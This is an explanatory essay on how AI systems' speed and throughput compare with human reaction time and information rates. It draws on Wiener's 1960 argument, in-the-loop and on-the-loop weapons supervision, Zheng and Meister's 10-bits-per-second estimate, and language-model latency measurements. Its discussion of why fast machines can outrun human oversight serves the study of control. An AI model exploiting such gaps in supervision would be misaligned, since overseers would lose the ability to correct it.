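# How the speed and information capacity of AI differ from human judgement

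## Why a difference in speed becomes a problem of control

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that would otherwise need human judgement, such as driving a car, trading shares or writing software. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal and may need minutes or days to make a decision. An AI system can act much faster, read far more in the same time and run as thousands of copies, although some systems respond more slowly than a person does.

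These differences affect who controls a machine as well as how well it performs, because somebody has to notice when the machine goes wrong, judge what is wrong and correct it. The person or institution that does this is the machine's supervisor. Examples include a driver watching an automated car, a programmer checking AI-written code and a financial regulator. Often the machine is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system, with little or no human input between actions.

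### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from a signal to the first response to it, which in a person is called reaction time. Throughput, or bandwidth, is the amount of information handled or work finished per unit of time. A supermarket checkout's throughput, for example, is the number of customers it serves in an hour.

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as the toss of a fair coin. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so picking one door out of eight takes 3 bits and drawing a card from a 52-card pack gives about 5.7. Engineers also use "bit" for a single binary digit in a computer's memory, which can hold at most one bit of information and often holds less. For language models, the AI systems that read and write text, the usual unit is the token, a piece of text that averages about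 three quarters of an English word. Because tokens measure the amount of text rather than the information in it, a comparison between people and machines has to keep tokens and bits separate.

Latency and throughput are independent of each other. *About bandwidth*, a slide from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives the example of a lorry that carries 10,000 tapes of 100 gigabytes each over 500 kilometres in 10 hours. The latency is 10 hours, and the throughput is 10¹⁵ bytes in 36,000 seconds, or about 28 gigabytes a second (the slide gives 270, a division error). Adding a second lorry alongside the first would double the throughput without changing the latency.

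A 1990s telephone modem is the opposite case. The one described in TidBITS's *Bandwidth and Latency*, an essay on home networking, sends 33,000 bits a second and has a latency of 100 milliseconds. Ten characters make 80 bits, which take 2.4 milliseconds to send at that rate, but the latency means they arrive after 102.4 milliseconds. A message of N bits takes L + N/R seconds, where L is the latency and R the throughput, so delivery time depends mostly on latency for small messages and on throughput for large ones. The lorry moves nearly seven million times as much data per second as this modem, but takes 360,000 times as long to deliver any of it.

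The essay also passes on a lesson from David Cheriton of Stanford University: several slow links side by side make one link of higher bandwidth, but no number of links with bad latency will make a link with good latency. Much of the confusion between the two comes from the word "faster", which can describe either. A Boeing 747 and a Boeing 737 both cruise at about 500 miles an hour, but the 747 seats 500 passengers and the 737 seats 150. The 747 can therefore take 1,500 people to London in three trips instead of ten, though each passenger's flight takes just as long. Concorde carried only 100 passengers, but it flew at 1,350 miles an hour, so they arrived sooner.

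The claim that AI is faster than people can mean three things. The first is lower latency, or a shorter time to the first response, as when an automated car brakes before a driver would have. The second is higher serial speed, or more steps per second in a task where each step depends on the one before, such as a long calculation or the search for a fault in a program. The third is more parallel work, because the operator runs many copies at once.

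A system can have one of these advantages without the others. A language model might pause for ten seconds before its first word and then write faster than anyone can read. A company that runs a thousand copies of an agent can finish a thousand separate tasks in the time of one, but a task of 600 steps that must be done in order, at one second each, takes ten minutes however many copies it runs. Each advantage also creates a different problem for the supervisor. A system with low latency may act before she notices anything. Serial speed determines how many more actions it takes while she decides what to do, and parallel work determines how much she has to review.

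### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* in May 1960, is a version of a lecture he gave in Chicago the previous December on the dangers of automation. In it, Wiener entirely rejected a view he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. On this view, a machine must therefore remain subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy at any time. Much of Wiener's argument against this view concerns time.

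Wiener starts from the premise that machines act far more rapidly and precisely than people over a limited range of operation. A machine can therefore outdo people at a task without being more intelligent than they are. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, he was more specific about this range, saying that computers were extremely good at rapid work on well-presented data but compared poorly with people on data that "haven't yet jelled". Today's language models take in unsorted text of all kinds, so the range is now much wider than the one he had in mind.

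Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any element of a machine's behaviour eventually, but they may not understand how it did a task until long after it has finished. By then, their criticism of the machine is no longer relevant. He concluded that, to prevent a disaster, people's understanding has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance.

He illustrated this with a car that may hit a wall before its driver can sense the danger and react. The driver knows what to do and his brakes work, so the only problem is the time he takes to respond.

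Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about the position of his body. Wiener's point was that human action depends on feedback, a continual supply of information about its own results. The power to stop a machine is therefore not enough to control it. If the machine processes incoming data faster than people can follow, they may not know until too late that they should turn it off.

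Wiener thought programming made this worse, because it leaves the designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. His evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

The bottle factory is the slowest of his examples and perhaps the most instructive. An owner programs a factory for maximum productivity, and it fills his warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. He goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Quick reflexes would not help him, because the bottles accumulate before he finds out that they are unsaleable. Here a delay of months causes the same loss of control as a fraction of a second did in the car.

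Wiener therefore concluded that if a machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they have put into the machine is the one they really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". People can start with a rough statement of what they want and correct it as they go only if the machine is slow or its effects can be undone. Wiener feared a badly stated purpose most in war, where a machine trained on war games might win on points by sacrificing national survival if the rules of the game had left survival out.

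Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a well-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This counts against Wiener's talk of machines that show originality and escape their makers, but it does little to weaken his argument from time, because the bottle factory has no will either and ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified. Samuel evidently remained unpersuaded, since in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* he praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed, in contrast to the 1960 article.

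Supervisors do not have to rely on their own reflexes. They can fit a cut-out that acts at machine speed, much as a fuse protects a house while everyone in it is asleep. This avoids the driver's problem, but somebody must still decide in advance what should trip the cut-out, and a badly chosen limit will fail for the same reason as a badly chosen purpose. The task is smaller, since a few dangerous conditions are usually easier to write down than everything one wants, but it still requires the foresight Wiener demanded.

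Wiener also gave no figure for how fast is too fast, and near the end he widened the claim in a way that makes any single threshold look unlikely. He wrote that similar problems arise whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. His example was the individual scientist, who is the faster partner because fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life. The scientist therefore sees only a small part of the process he contributes to, and can only partly check whether it still serves the ends he cares about. Wiener asserted this symmetry without proving it, though control theory has since specified the exact conditions under which a late correction fails or does harm. If he was right, a machine's speed matters mainly in relation to the supervisor's speed and to the pace of the process both are trying to steer.

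### In the loop and on the loop

People who design and regulate automated systems have two standard ways of keeping a supervisor involved. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Both terms are common in writing about weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, uses "in the loop" for robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, and "on the loop" for robots that can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Robots that act without any human input are "out of the loop". The US Department of Defense instead used "semi-autonomous weapon system" for the kind that needs a human command, according to Human Rights Watch (2013).

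Human slowness has different effects in the two arrangements. With a person in the loop, the system must wait for approval before it acts, however quickly it works, so the owner loses some of the speed he bought it for. He may also run out of reviewers. An agent that asked for approval every ten seconds would make 2,880 requests in an eight-hour day, and a careful reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 96 hours to answer them.

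When a human is on the loop, supervising the machine with the power to veto its actions, the machine keeps its speed, and any harm falls on whatever it acts upon. A veto is useful only if the human can notice a fault, judge it and act before the machine's action can no longer be undone. Human Rights Watch quotes the military analyst Peter W. Singer on the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The operator has half a second to veto the system's action, and Singer adds that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

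Requiring approval in advance can also become a weak form of control, because events continue while the machine waits. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, needs its operator's command to fire, and the operator must give it almost at once if the interceptor is to meet the rocket. This operator formally has more authority than the C-RAM's, but hardly more time for judgement. There is also pressure to adopt the looser arrangement. In a planning document cited by Human Rights Watch, the US Air Force expected people to move increasingly from being in the loop to being on it.

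Whether a supervisor can do the job therefore depends largely on quantities that can be measured. For people, these include how long they take to notice a signal, how much longer they need to reach a judgement they would stand by, and how many bits a second they can use in the process. For an AI system, they include how soon it responds, how many steps it then takes each second, how many copies run at once, and how much each copy can read. It also matters how long a mistake remains correctable, and whether that deadline is set by the machine or by something outside it, such as a rocket in flight or a market for bottles. The same figures bear on whether AI differs in kind from the automation that Wiener knew, or only in degree.

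## How quickly people react and how much information they handle

### Simple reaction time

Pressing a button when a light comes on is about the simplest response a person can make to a signal. The person knows beforehand what the signal will be and how to respond, so the delay, which psychologists call simple reaction time, is close to the shortest they can achieve on purpose. Francis Galton, who made the first such measurements in the nineteenth century, recorded times of 181 to 189 milliseconds in people aged 18 to 60.

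Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65. Each person clicked a mouse as soon as a black-and-white bull's-eye appeared to the left or right of a cross in the centre of a screen, 120 times in about four minutes. The average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or about 213 after subtracting the delay from the monitor and mouse. Equipment can add as much as 100 milliseconds to such measurements, which may partly explain why the averages in other recent studies range from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds.

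Woods and colleagues also gave their subjects a finger-tapping test to measure how much of the reaction time each person spent making the movement. Subtracting that from the reaction time left 131 milliseconds for detecting the bull's-eye. In that time, the eye converts light into nerve signals, the signals travel to the brain, and the brain registers that something has appeared. The movement took the other 100 milliseconds or so. The side of the screen on which the bull's-eye appeared made a difference of only about 8 milliseconds. Older subjects detected the bull's-eye as fast as younger ones but moved more slowly. The group aged 59 to 65 reacted only 21 milliseconds slower than the group aged 18 to 24.

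According to *Features of Psychomotor Coordination in Adolescents with Neuropsychiatric Pathology*, people also start a movement slightly later than the average time they need to prepare it, which reduces the risk of moving before they are ready. They begin correcting a movement already under way much sooner. In *Effects of Aging on Postural Responses to Visual Perturbations During Fast Pointing*, when a target jumped as young adults reached for it, their fingers began to change course after 112 milliseconds, about half the time a mouse click takes.

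Starting a correction also takes much less time than completing it. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* describes a computer model of animals regaining their balance after a push by continually sensing and correcting their posture. Recovery took about 7.7 times as long as the delay between sensing and moving, whatever the animal's size.

A fifth of a second is best treated as a minimum reaction time. A supervisor will rarely react as fast as the New Zealanders, who were waiting for a signal that came every second or two and needed only one response. A driver who has to take back control of an automated car, for instance, usually needs seconds.

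### Choosing between responses

Reactions slow down when a person has to choose what to do. In 1885 the German philosopher Merkel, whose experiment *Information Theory and Cognition* describes, showed people the Arabic numerals 1 to 5 and the Roman numerals I to V and assigned each numeral to one of their ten fingers. They rested their fingers on ten keys and lifted the one that matched. William Hick took up Merkel's data in 1952, ran his own experiments with up to ten lamps, and found that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Ray Hyman repeated the work a year later and expressed it in bits. For n equally likely options, the Hick-Hyman law is:

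RT = a + b log₂ n

Here RT is the reaction time, a is the fixed time for sensing and moving, and b is the extra time for each bit of information in the choice. Doubling the number of options adds one bit, so going from 2 options to 4 slows the reaction as much as going from 50 to 100.

*Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* puts *b* at typically 30 to 40 milliseconds per bit. With a single option, the logarithm is zero and the law reduces to RT = *a*, so the 213 milliseconds that Woods and colleagues measured can serve as an estimate of *a*. If *b* is 35, a choice between 2 options takes 213 + 35 × 1 = 248 milliseconds, and a choice among 8 takes 213 + 35 × 3 = 318 milliseconds.

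Hick's original version gives much longer reaction times. He counted "no signal" as an extra option and left out the fixed term, so his law is RT = b log₂(n + 1). In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey of human information rates published in *Neuron*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, or 200 milliseconds per bit. At that rate, the reaction time is 317 milliseconds with 2 options and 634 milliseconds with 8.

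Much of the difference probably comes from how familiar the task is. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* notes that the number of options seems to stop affecting reaction time when the link between signal and response is very simple or over-learned. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many options they had. Practice can therefore remove much of the delay caused by having more options, but only in situations that somebody foresaw and rehearsed.

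These findings also weaken Hick's interpretation of the slope, b, as a measure of the brain's capacity as a communication channel. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes the psychologist Donald Laming, who rejected this interpretation on mathematical grounds. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved his capacity theorem for channels whose sender can choose an efficient way to encode messages, for example by grouping many together. A person watching lamps gets one signal at a time, so the signals can't be grouped this way. Hick's law still describes well how unpractised people slow down, but b is not a constant of the human brain.

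### The wait before a second decision

A person who has begun one decision cannot start another straight away. Psychologists demonstrate this by giving someone two signals in quick succession, each requiring its own response. The second response comes later than it would alone. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

The usual explanation is that the two tasks can overlap until they reach the stage of choosing a response, which a person can do for only one task at a time. Suppose perceiving, choosing and moving take 100 milliseconds each, so that a person responds to a single signal after 300 milliseconds. If a second signal arrives 50 milliseconds after the first, she has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but is busy choosing her first response until 200. She therefore makes her second response at 400 milliseconds, 350 after the second signal.

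When signals keep arriving faster than a person can choose responses, the delays build up. If a signal arrived every 80 milliseconds and each choice took 100, the delay between signal and response would grow by 20 milliseconds with each signal.

Zheng and Meister see the same restriction in slower kinds of thought. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. A guest at a noisy party can follow only one conversation at a time. The senses, by contrast, work in parallel, with about a million nerve fibres leaving each eye.

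Nobody knows what causes the restriction. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely, since a simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons has reproduced many features of simple decisions, and the human brain has billions. Zheng and Meister discuss an evolutionary explanation, in which the first nervous systems steered an animal towards food and, because the animal was in only one place, had only one such decision to make at a time. This might explain why the restriction arose, but not what in the brain maintains it, so it is hard to say whether training or technology could ever remove it.

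### Reading, deliberating and meeting

Most supervision involves reading, which takes minutes rather than milliseconds. An adult reads English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a figure in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of language in people and machines. A 500-word page therefore takes about two minutes and a 10,000-word report about 42. Speed readers can reach 700 words a minute, but Zheng and Meister note that their comprehension suffers.

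Deliberation has no comparable constant, because its length depends on the question, the evidence and the deadline. But it takes at least as long as the reading and talking it requires. Someone who must decide alone based on that 10,000-word report cannot responsibly finish in under 42 minutes, and will need longer to compare several options because she considers them one at a time.

Adding members to a committee may improve its decision but can hardly speed it up, because members can read together but must speak in turn. Five members who read the report at the same time still need 42 minutes. If each then speaks for 1,000 words at 160 words a minute, the rate that Zheng and Meister give for a comfortable presentation, the discussion takes another 31 minutes. With ten members, it would take about an hour. These figures leave out the time needed to think, schedule the meeting and write down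 the result, which in many organisations is longer than the reading and discussion combined.

Even this very efficient committee takes about 20,000 times as long to respond as a person takes to click a mouse. Comparisons between people and machines therefore depend heavily on which kind of human response the supervisor's job requires.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister, who work at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that human throughput is about 10 bits a second in almost any task. Their method begins with an observer who is trying to predict what a person will do in the next second. The observer's uncertainty is the entropy of the possible actions:

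H(A) = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each action and the sum runs over all of them. For N equally likely actions this is the familiar log₂ N bits, and when some actions are likelier than others it is less. The information in the person's behaviour is then:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the whole context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. It represents noise, including the person's errors. The task also determines which actions count as different. A typist who strikes a key in 91 milliseconds instead of 92 produces the same text, so the difference adds no information. If she makes no errors, the second term is zero and all of the entropy counts as information.

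An advanced typist copies a handwritten text at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits. English is much more predictable than that, since a "q", for instance, nearly always brings a "u", and Shannon estimated its entropy in 1951 at only about 1 bit a character. With 5 characters to a word, the typist's rate is:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

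In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview with both researchers, Meister explains this as a choice among the roughly 1,000 (about 2¹⁰) different strings of letters the typist could have produced in that second. Expert typists seem to depend on the predictability of English, because they slow down sharply when typing random characters.

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to argue that slow fingers don't explain how slowly people handle information. In this sport, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In a record solution of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits a second, while barely using his fingers. If movement were the bottleneck, competitors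 would spend much more time solving than looking, but they tend to divide their time about equally.

Short-term memory may have held him back instead. To check this, Zheng and Meister looked at contests that require people to remember for longer. One record holder studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after five minutes. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the record holder took in nearly 18 bits a second, and the longer wait did not lower the rate. The rates in their full list range from about 5 to 50 bits a second.

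| Activity | Bits per second | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes |
| Choosing a response to a lamp | about 5 | Hick's and Hyman's experiments |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 | 3 to 4 pieces placed a second |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| StarCraft, professional players | 10 | Key presses, at 1 bit each or less |
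| Rapid arm movements between targets | 10–12 | Bursts of about 15 seconds |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per glance |
| Speaking | 39 | Recordings in 17 languages |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | Drawings shown for half a second |

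At 10 bits a second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years. Machines don't have this limit, and developers of StarCraft programs have to slow them to human rates of action to make matches against people fair.

### How far to trust the figures

The rates for reading, speech and object recognition, at the bottom of the table, are three to five times the headline figure. The object recognition rate has the weakest support. It comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 line drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each drawing is one of 1,000 familiar things, two names carry 20 bits, which over half a second is 40 bits a second. The experiment measured only a single burst, so it doesn't show that anyone could sustain that rate.

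The figure for reading also looks too high. Zheng and Meister derived it from eye movements. A reader's gaze rests on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in 7 to 9 letters, which is 28 to 45 characters a second, or 28 to 45 bits at 1 bit per character. That speed equals 336 to 540 five-letter words a minute, well above the 238 that Xie and Alanwar report. At 238 words a minute, a reader covers about 20 characters a second, so the rate is probably closer to 20 bits a second.

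The measured information rate of speech depends on the unit used. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives 39 bits a second at the level of speech sounds and about 13 at the level of words. The lower figure is closer to what a listener learns, because much of what she hears in a syllable is predictable from the rest of the sentence. It also matches Zheng and Meister's estimate for listening.

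These corrections bring the rates for the activities closer to 10 bits a second, but the rates still differ. Zheng and Meister say that many of their numbers are rough and could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Xie and Alanwar collected other estimates, including 40 bits a second for conscious processing and 52 for cognition, so "tens of bits a second at most" is a safer summary than "ten".

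Zheng and Meister also argue that far more information enters the senses than people use. A light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can produce about 100 distinguishable voltages and change about 20 times a second, which gives it a capacity of about 270 bits a second. Each eye has 6 million cones, so its total capacity is about 1.6 billion bits a second. They conclude that people use about one in every hundred million bits they receive, a ratio Meister calls the largest unexplained number in brain science.

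This ratio is less certain than the output rate because it depends on where the input is measured. Zheng and Meister put the limit for the optic nerve, which carries the eye's output to the brain, at 100 million bits a second. Xie and Alanwar report an estimate of about 10 million, which researchers scaled up to the human eye from recordings of guinea pig retinas. The ratio also compares the most the cones could carry with what people actually do, and cones facing a blank wall carry very little. Even by the lowest of these estimates, about a million bits enter the brain for each one that affects a person's choices.

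### What the measure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the survey omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would produce a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. In a published comment, summarised by Xie and Alanwar, he and J. Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit holds for deliberate thought, but that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the nervous system's neurons and carries most of a person's information.

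Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and has a commercial interest in the question, estimated that posture alone carries about 465 bits a second. It assumed 14 groups of joints, each with only 10 possible positions, recorded 10 times a second. Each recorded position carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

The calculation treats every position as equally likely and independent of the others, which is the same mistake as assuming a typist produces 4.7 bits per keystroke. A knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent, and a walking person's joints move together in a regular pattern. The true figure must be lower, perhaps much lower, though it could still be well above 10 bits per second.

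Zheng and Meister had considered a related objection, that people unconsciously absorb a lot from what they see. Their counterexample is a famous experiment in which kittens were raised among vertical stripes and the visual areas of their brains adapted to these surroundings. The kittens had seen lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this perfectly takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example suggests that slow unconscious learning can involve very little information, but it does not address Sauerbrei's objection, which was about moment-to-moment control.

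The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner brain", which makes decisions using the few bits that matter. Sauerbrei's examples belong mostly to the outer brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, interprets the measure the same way. A skilled cube solver chooses only a few turns a second, and each choice sets off a precise sequence of finger movements. The measure doesn't count those movements separately because they carry out a choice she has already made. The slower rate is the relevant one for supervision, since noticing a fault and deciding what to do about it are deliberate acts. An expert driver who corrects a skid by feel uses the faster system, but she can do so only because she is holding the wheel.

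More fundamentally, bits may not measure the worth of a judgement at all. A jury that deliberates for a week and returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty produces at most one bit, which a typist produces in a tenth of a second. A supervisor who approves or refuses a machine's request also produces at most one bit. If one request in a hundred deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer's decisions average only 0.08 bits each, because someone who always guessed "approve" would be right 99% of the time. Yet almost all the value of the reviewer's work comes from refusing that one request.

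The formula does not separate good judgement from bad either. A reviewer who refused every sound request and approved every dangerous one would score as high as a perfect reviewer, since in both cases anyone who knew the request could predict the answer. Zheng and Meister themselves say that information theory is no "magic bullet", and they compare only tasks that have a clear criterion for success. Their figures can be used to estimate how much evidence a supervisor can take in and how many separate choices she can make, but not how long a sound decision takes or how good a decision will be.

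### Brain-computer interfaces

If people are slow because of their fingers and voices, a direct connection to the brain should help. Elon Musk gave this as the reason for his company Neuralink, which makes brain implants. In a 2018 interview that Zheng and Meister quote, he said that "we have a bandwidth problem", that fingers are too slow, and that a high-bandwidth interface would let people live in symbiosis with AI.

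A person who handles 10 bits a second could do any of about 1,000 things in the next second, which makes her feel that she could do them all at once, though she can do only one. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of a brain implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes it had.

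The interfaces in their survey were slower than that. One implant let a paralysed person write 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, by imagining the movements of a pen. Another decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second when calculated the same way as for the typist.

Devices that need no surgery can be much slower still. In 2026, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported that people pointed and clicked at 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with Brainfingers, a device worn on a headband, and at about 5 to 6 with an ordinary mouse. We can infer little about the best implants from one headband, but the result does show how well people perform by hand.

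These rates don't settle the argument with Musk, because an interface that is slower than a hand cannot show whether the mind behind it is faster. Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* argues that Zheng and Meister's conclusion depends on assuming that 10 bits a second captures everything people do. Jiang separates three things that engineers and commentators call bandwidth: the amount of neural activity a device records, the amount of information a computer can extract from it, and the rate at which a person can express what she means. Recording more neural activity need not increase the rate of expression by the same amount.

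Many electrodes could be worth having even if people are limited to tens of bits a second, because the brain signals that represent a word or a movement are faint, noisy and widely spread. A device may have to record an enormous amount of data to recover even a slow message reliably. For a paralysed patient, more electrodes can make fluent speech possible rather than just a few commands. A healthy person is likely to gain much less. An implant that detected her decision before her hand moved could save at most the 100 milliseconds or so that the movement takes, and she would still need time to perceive the stimulus and decide.

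Jiang also points out that a device with access to more of the brain would pick up words a person considered and rejected, or actions she prepared and then cancelled. If she has to sort out which of these she means, the device is again limited by how fast she can choose and confirm. A computer could make some of those choices by guessing her intention, as predictive text does, but the result would reflect less of her own judgement as the computer guessed more.

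Jiang leaves open the possibility, in Musk's favor, that a faster stream of plans or meanings exists behind the slow one, since every measurement so far comes from people who acted through an ordinary body. Nobody has measured such a stream, and the speedcubing figures give some reason to doubt it, because the competitors took in information no faster when they had almost nothing to do with their hands.

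## How quickly AI systems respond and act

### Transistors and neurons

People who argue that AI will be vastly faster than humans often start by comparing hardware with neurons. A transistor, the electrical switch in a computer chip, can turn on and off about a billion times a second, while a neuron fires about 100 times a second. The transistor is therefore about ten million times faster. On the boldest reading, this means an AI system would do ten million years of thinking in one year.

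Both figures are rough. Many processors run at several gigahertz, and most neurons fire far less often than 100 times a second, although the brain can also use differences of microseconds to tell where a sound comes from. More accurate figures would not fix the argument, because a transistor switching or a neuron firing is not a thought. A ratio of thinking speeds would have to compare how long each system takes to produce something useful.

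To produce one token, a language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight (a number adjusted during training) that it uses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model whose official version came out in August 2026, uses 49 billion weights per token. That requires about 98 billion operations, each involving many transistor switches. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a regularly updated comparison of commercial models, listed the model's speed as 81 tokens a second in early November 2026, or about 12 milliseconds per token. In that time, a 1-gigahertz clock ticks 12 million times and a neuron firing at 100 hertz fires about once.

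The brain does much more in the time of one firing because billions of neurons work at once. Woods and colleagues found that the New Zealanders they tested needed 131 milliseconds to detect a bull's-eye, enough time for only about 13 firings in a row. A computer program limited to 13 simple steps in a row could do very little. The ten-million ratio compares only the speed of single parts, not how many work at once or how many steps a result takes.

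### How a language model writes an answer

The software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers, in which it combines information from different tokens and multiplies the results by its weights. It then produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

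The model can process all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, because they are known from the start. It has to write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how prompt length affects the wait for the first token. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic models prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, switched their reasoning off and asked for a one-word reply. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took 2.34 seconds to start replying to a prompt of 50,000 tokens and 15.14 seconds for one of 850,000. It therefore processed the additional 800,000 tokens in 12.8 seconds, or about 62,500 a second. According to Artificial Analysis, the same model writes 56 to 74 tokens a second, so it reads about a thousand times as fast as it writes.

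The wait does not always grow in proportion to the prompt. In the standard design, called full attention, the model compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Epoch AI therefore fitted this curve to its measurements:

T = α + βx + γx²

Here T is the time to the first token in seconds and x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, α is about 1.5, β is 20.5 and γ is 11.6. The curve gives 3.6 seconds for a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 27 seconds for one of 850,000. The squared term accounts for 8 of those 27 seconds. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, γ was indistinguishable from zero, so each additional 10,000 tokens added the same 0.13 seconds. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic relies much less on full attention, though timings are only indirect evidence of how a company has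 built its model.

### The memory limit on writing speed

To produce each token, the chip has to fetch the active weights, meaning those the model uses for that token, from memory. When a chip writes a single answer, it can do the arithmetic faster than it can fetch the numbers, so the fetching sets the limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active weights take up 49 gigabytes if each occupies one byte. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, reads about 8,000 gigabytes a second from its memory. Reading the weights once for each token would therefore limit the model to about 163 tokens a second (8,000 / 49). A person who reads 238 words a minute takes in about 5 tokens a second. At its limit, the model would write about 30 times as fast as that person reads.

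The model has 1.6 trillion weights, divided into many specialised blocks, but it uses only a few blocks for each token. If it used every weight for each token, the limit would fall to 8,000 / 1,600, or 5 tokens a second, which is about human reading speed.

Artificial Analysis measured 81 tokens a second, half the theoretical limit for one such chip. The measured speed is lower because a chip has to fetch stored results for all the earlier text as well as the weights, and because a model of this size needs several chips, which must wait for one another's results.

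The formula also shows how engineers can make a model write faster. They can divide the weights among several chips that read their shares at the same time, which multiplies the bandwidth. They can store each weight in half a byte, which doubles the limit to about 326 tokens a second but makes the weights less precise. They can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chip produces more than one token each time it fetches the weights. Operators can also serve many users with each fetch, which raises the chip's total throughput but doesn't speed up any individual answer.

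### Speeds in late 2026

The table gives figures from Artificial Analysis for 4 November 2026. Most leading models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the effort setting controls how much they write. Users usually don't see all of this reasoning.

| Model and effort setting | Tokens per second | Seconds to first token | Seconds to a complete 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
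| GPT-6.1 Terra, no reasoning | 85 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 96 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 50 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 67 | 348 | 356 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 89 | 152 | 158 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 94 | 627 | 633 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

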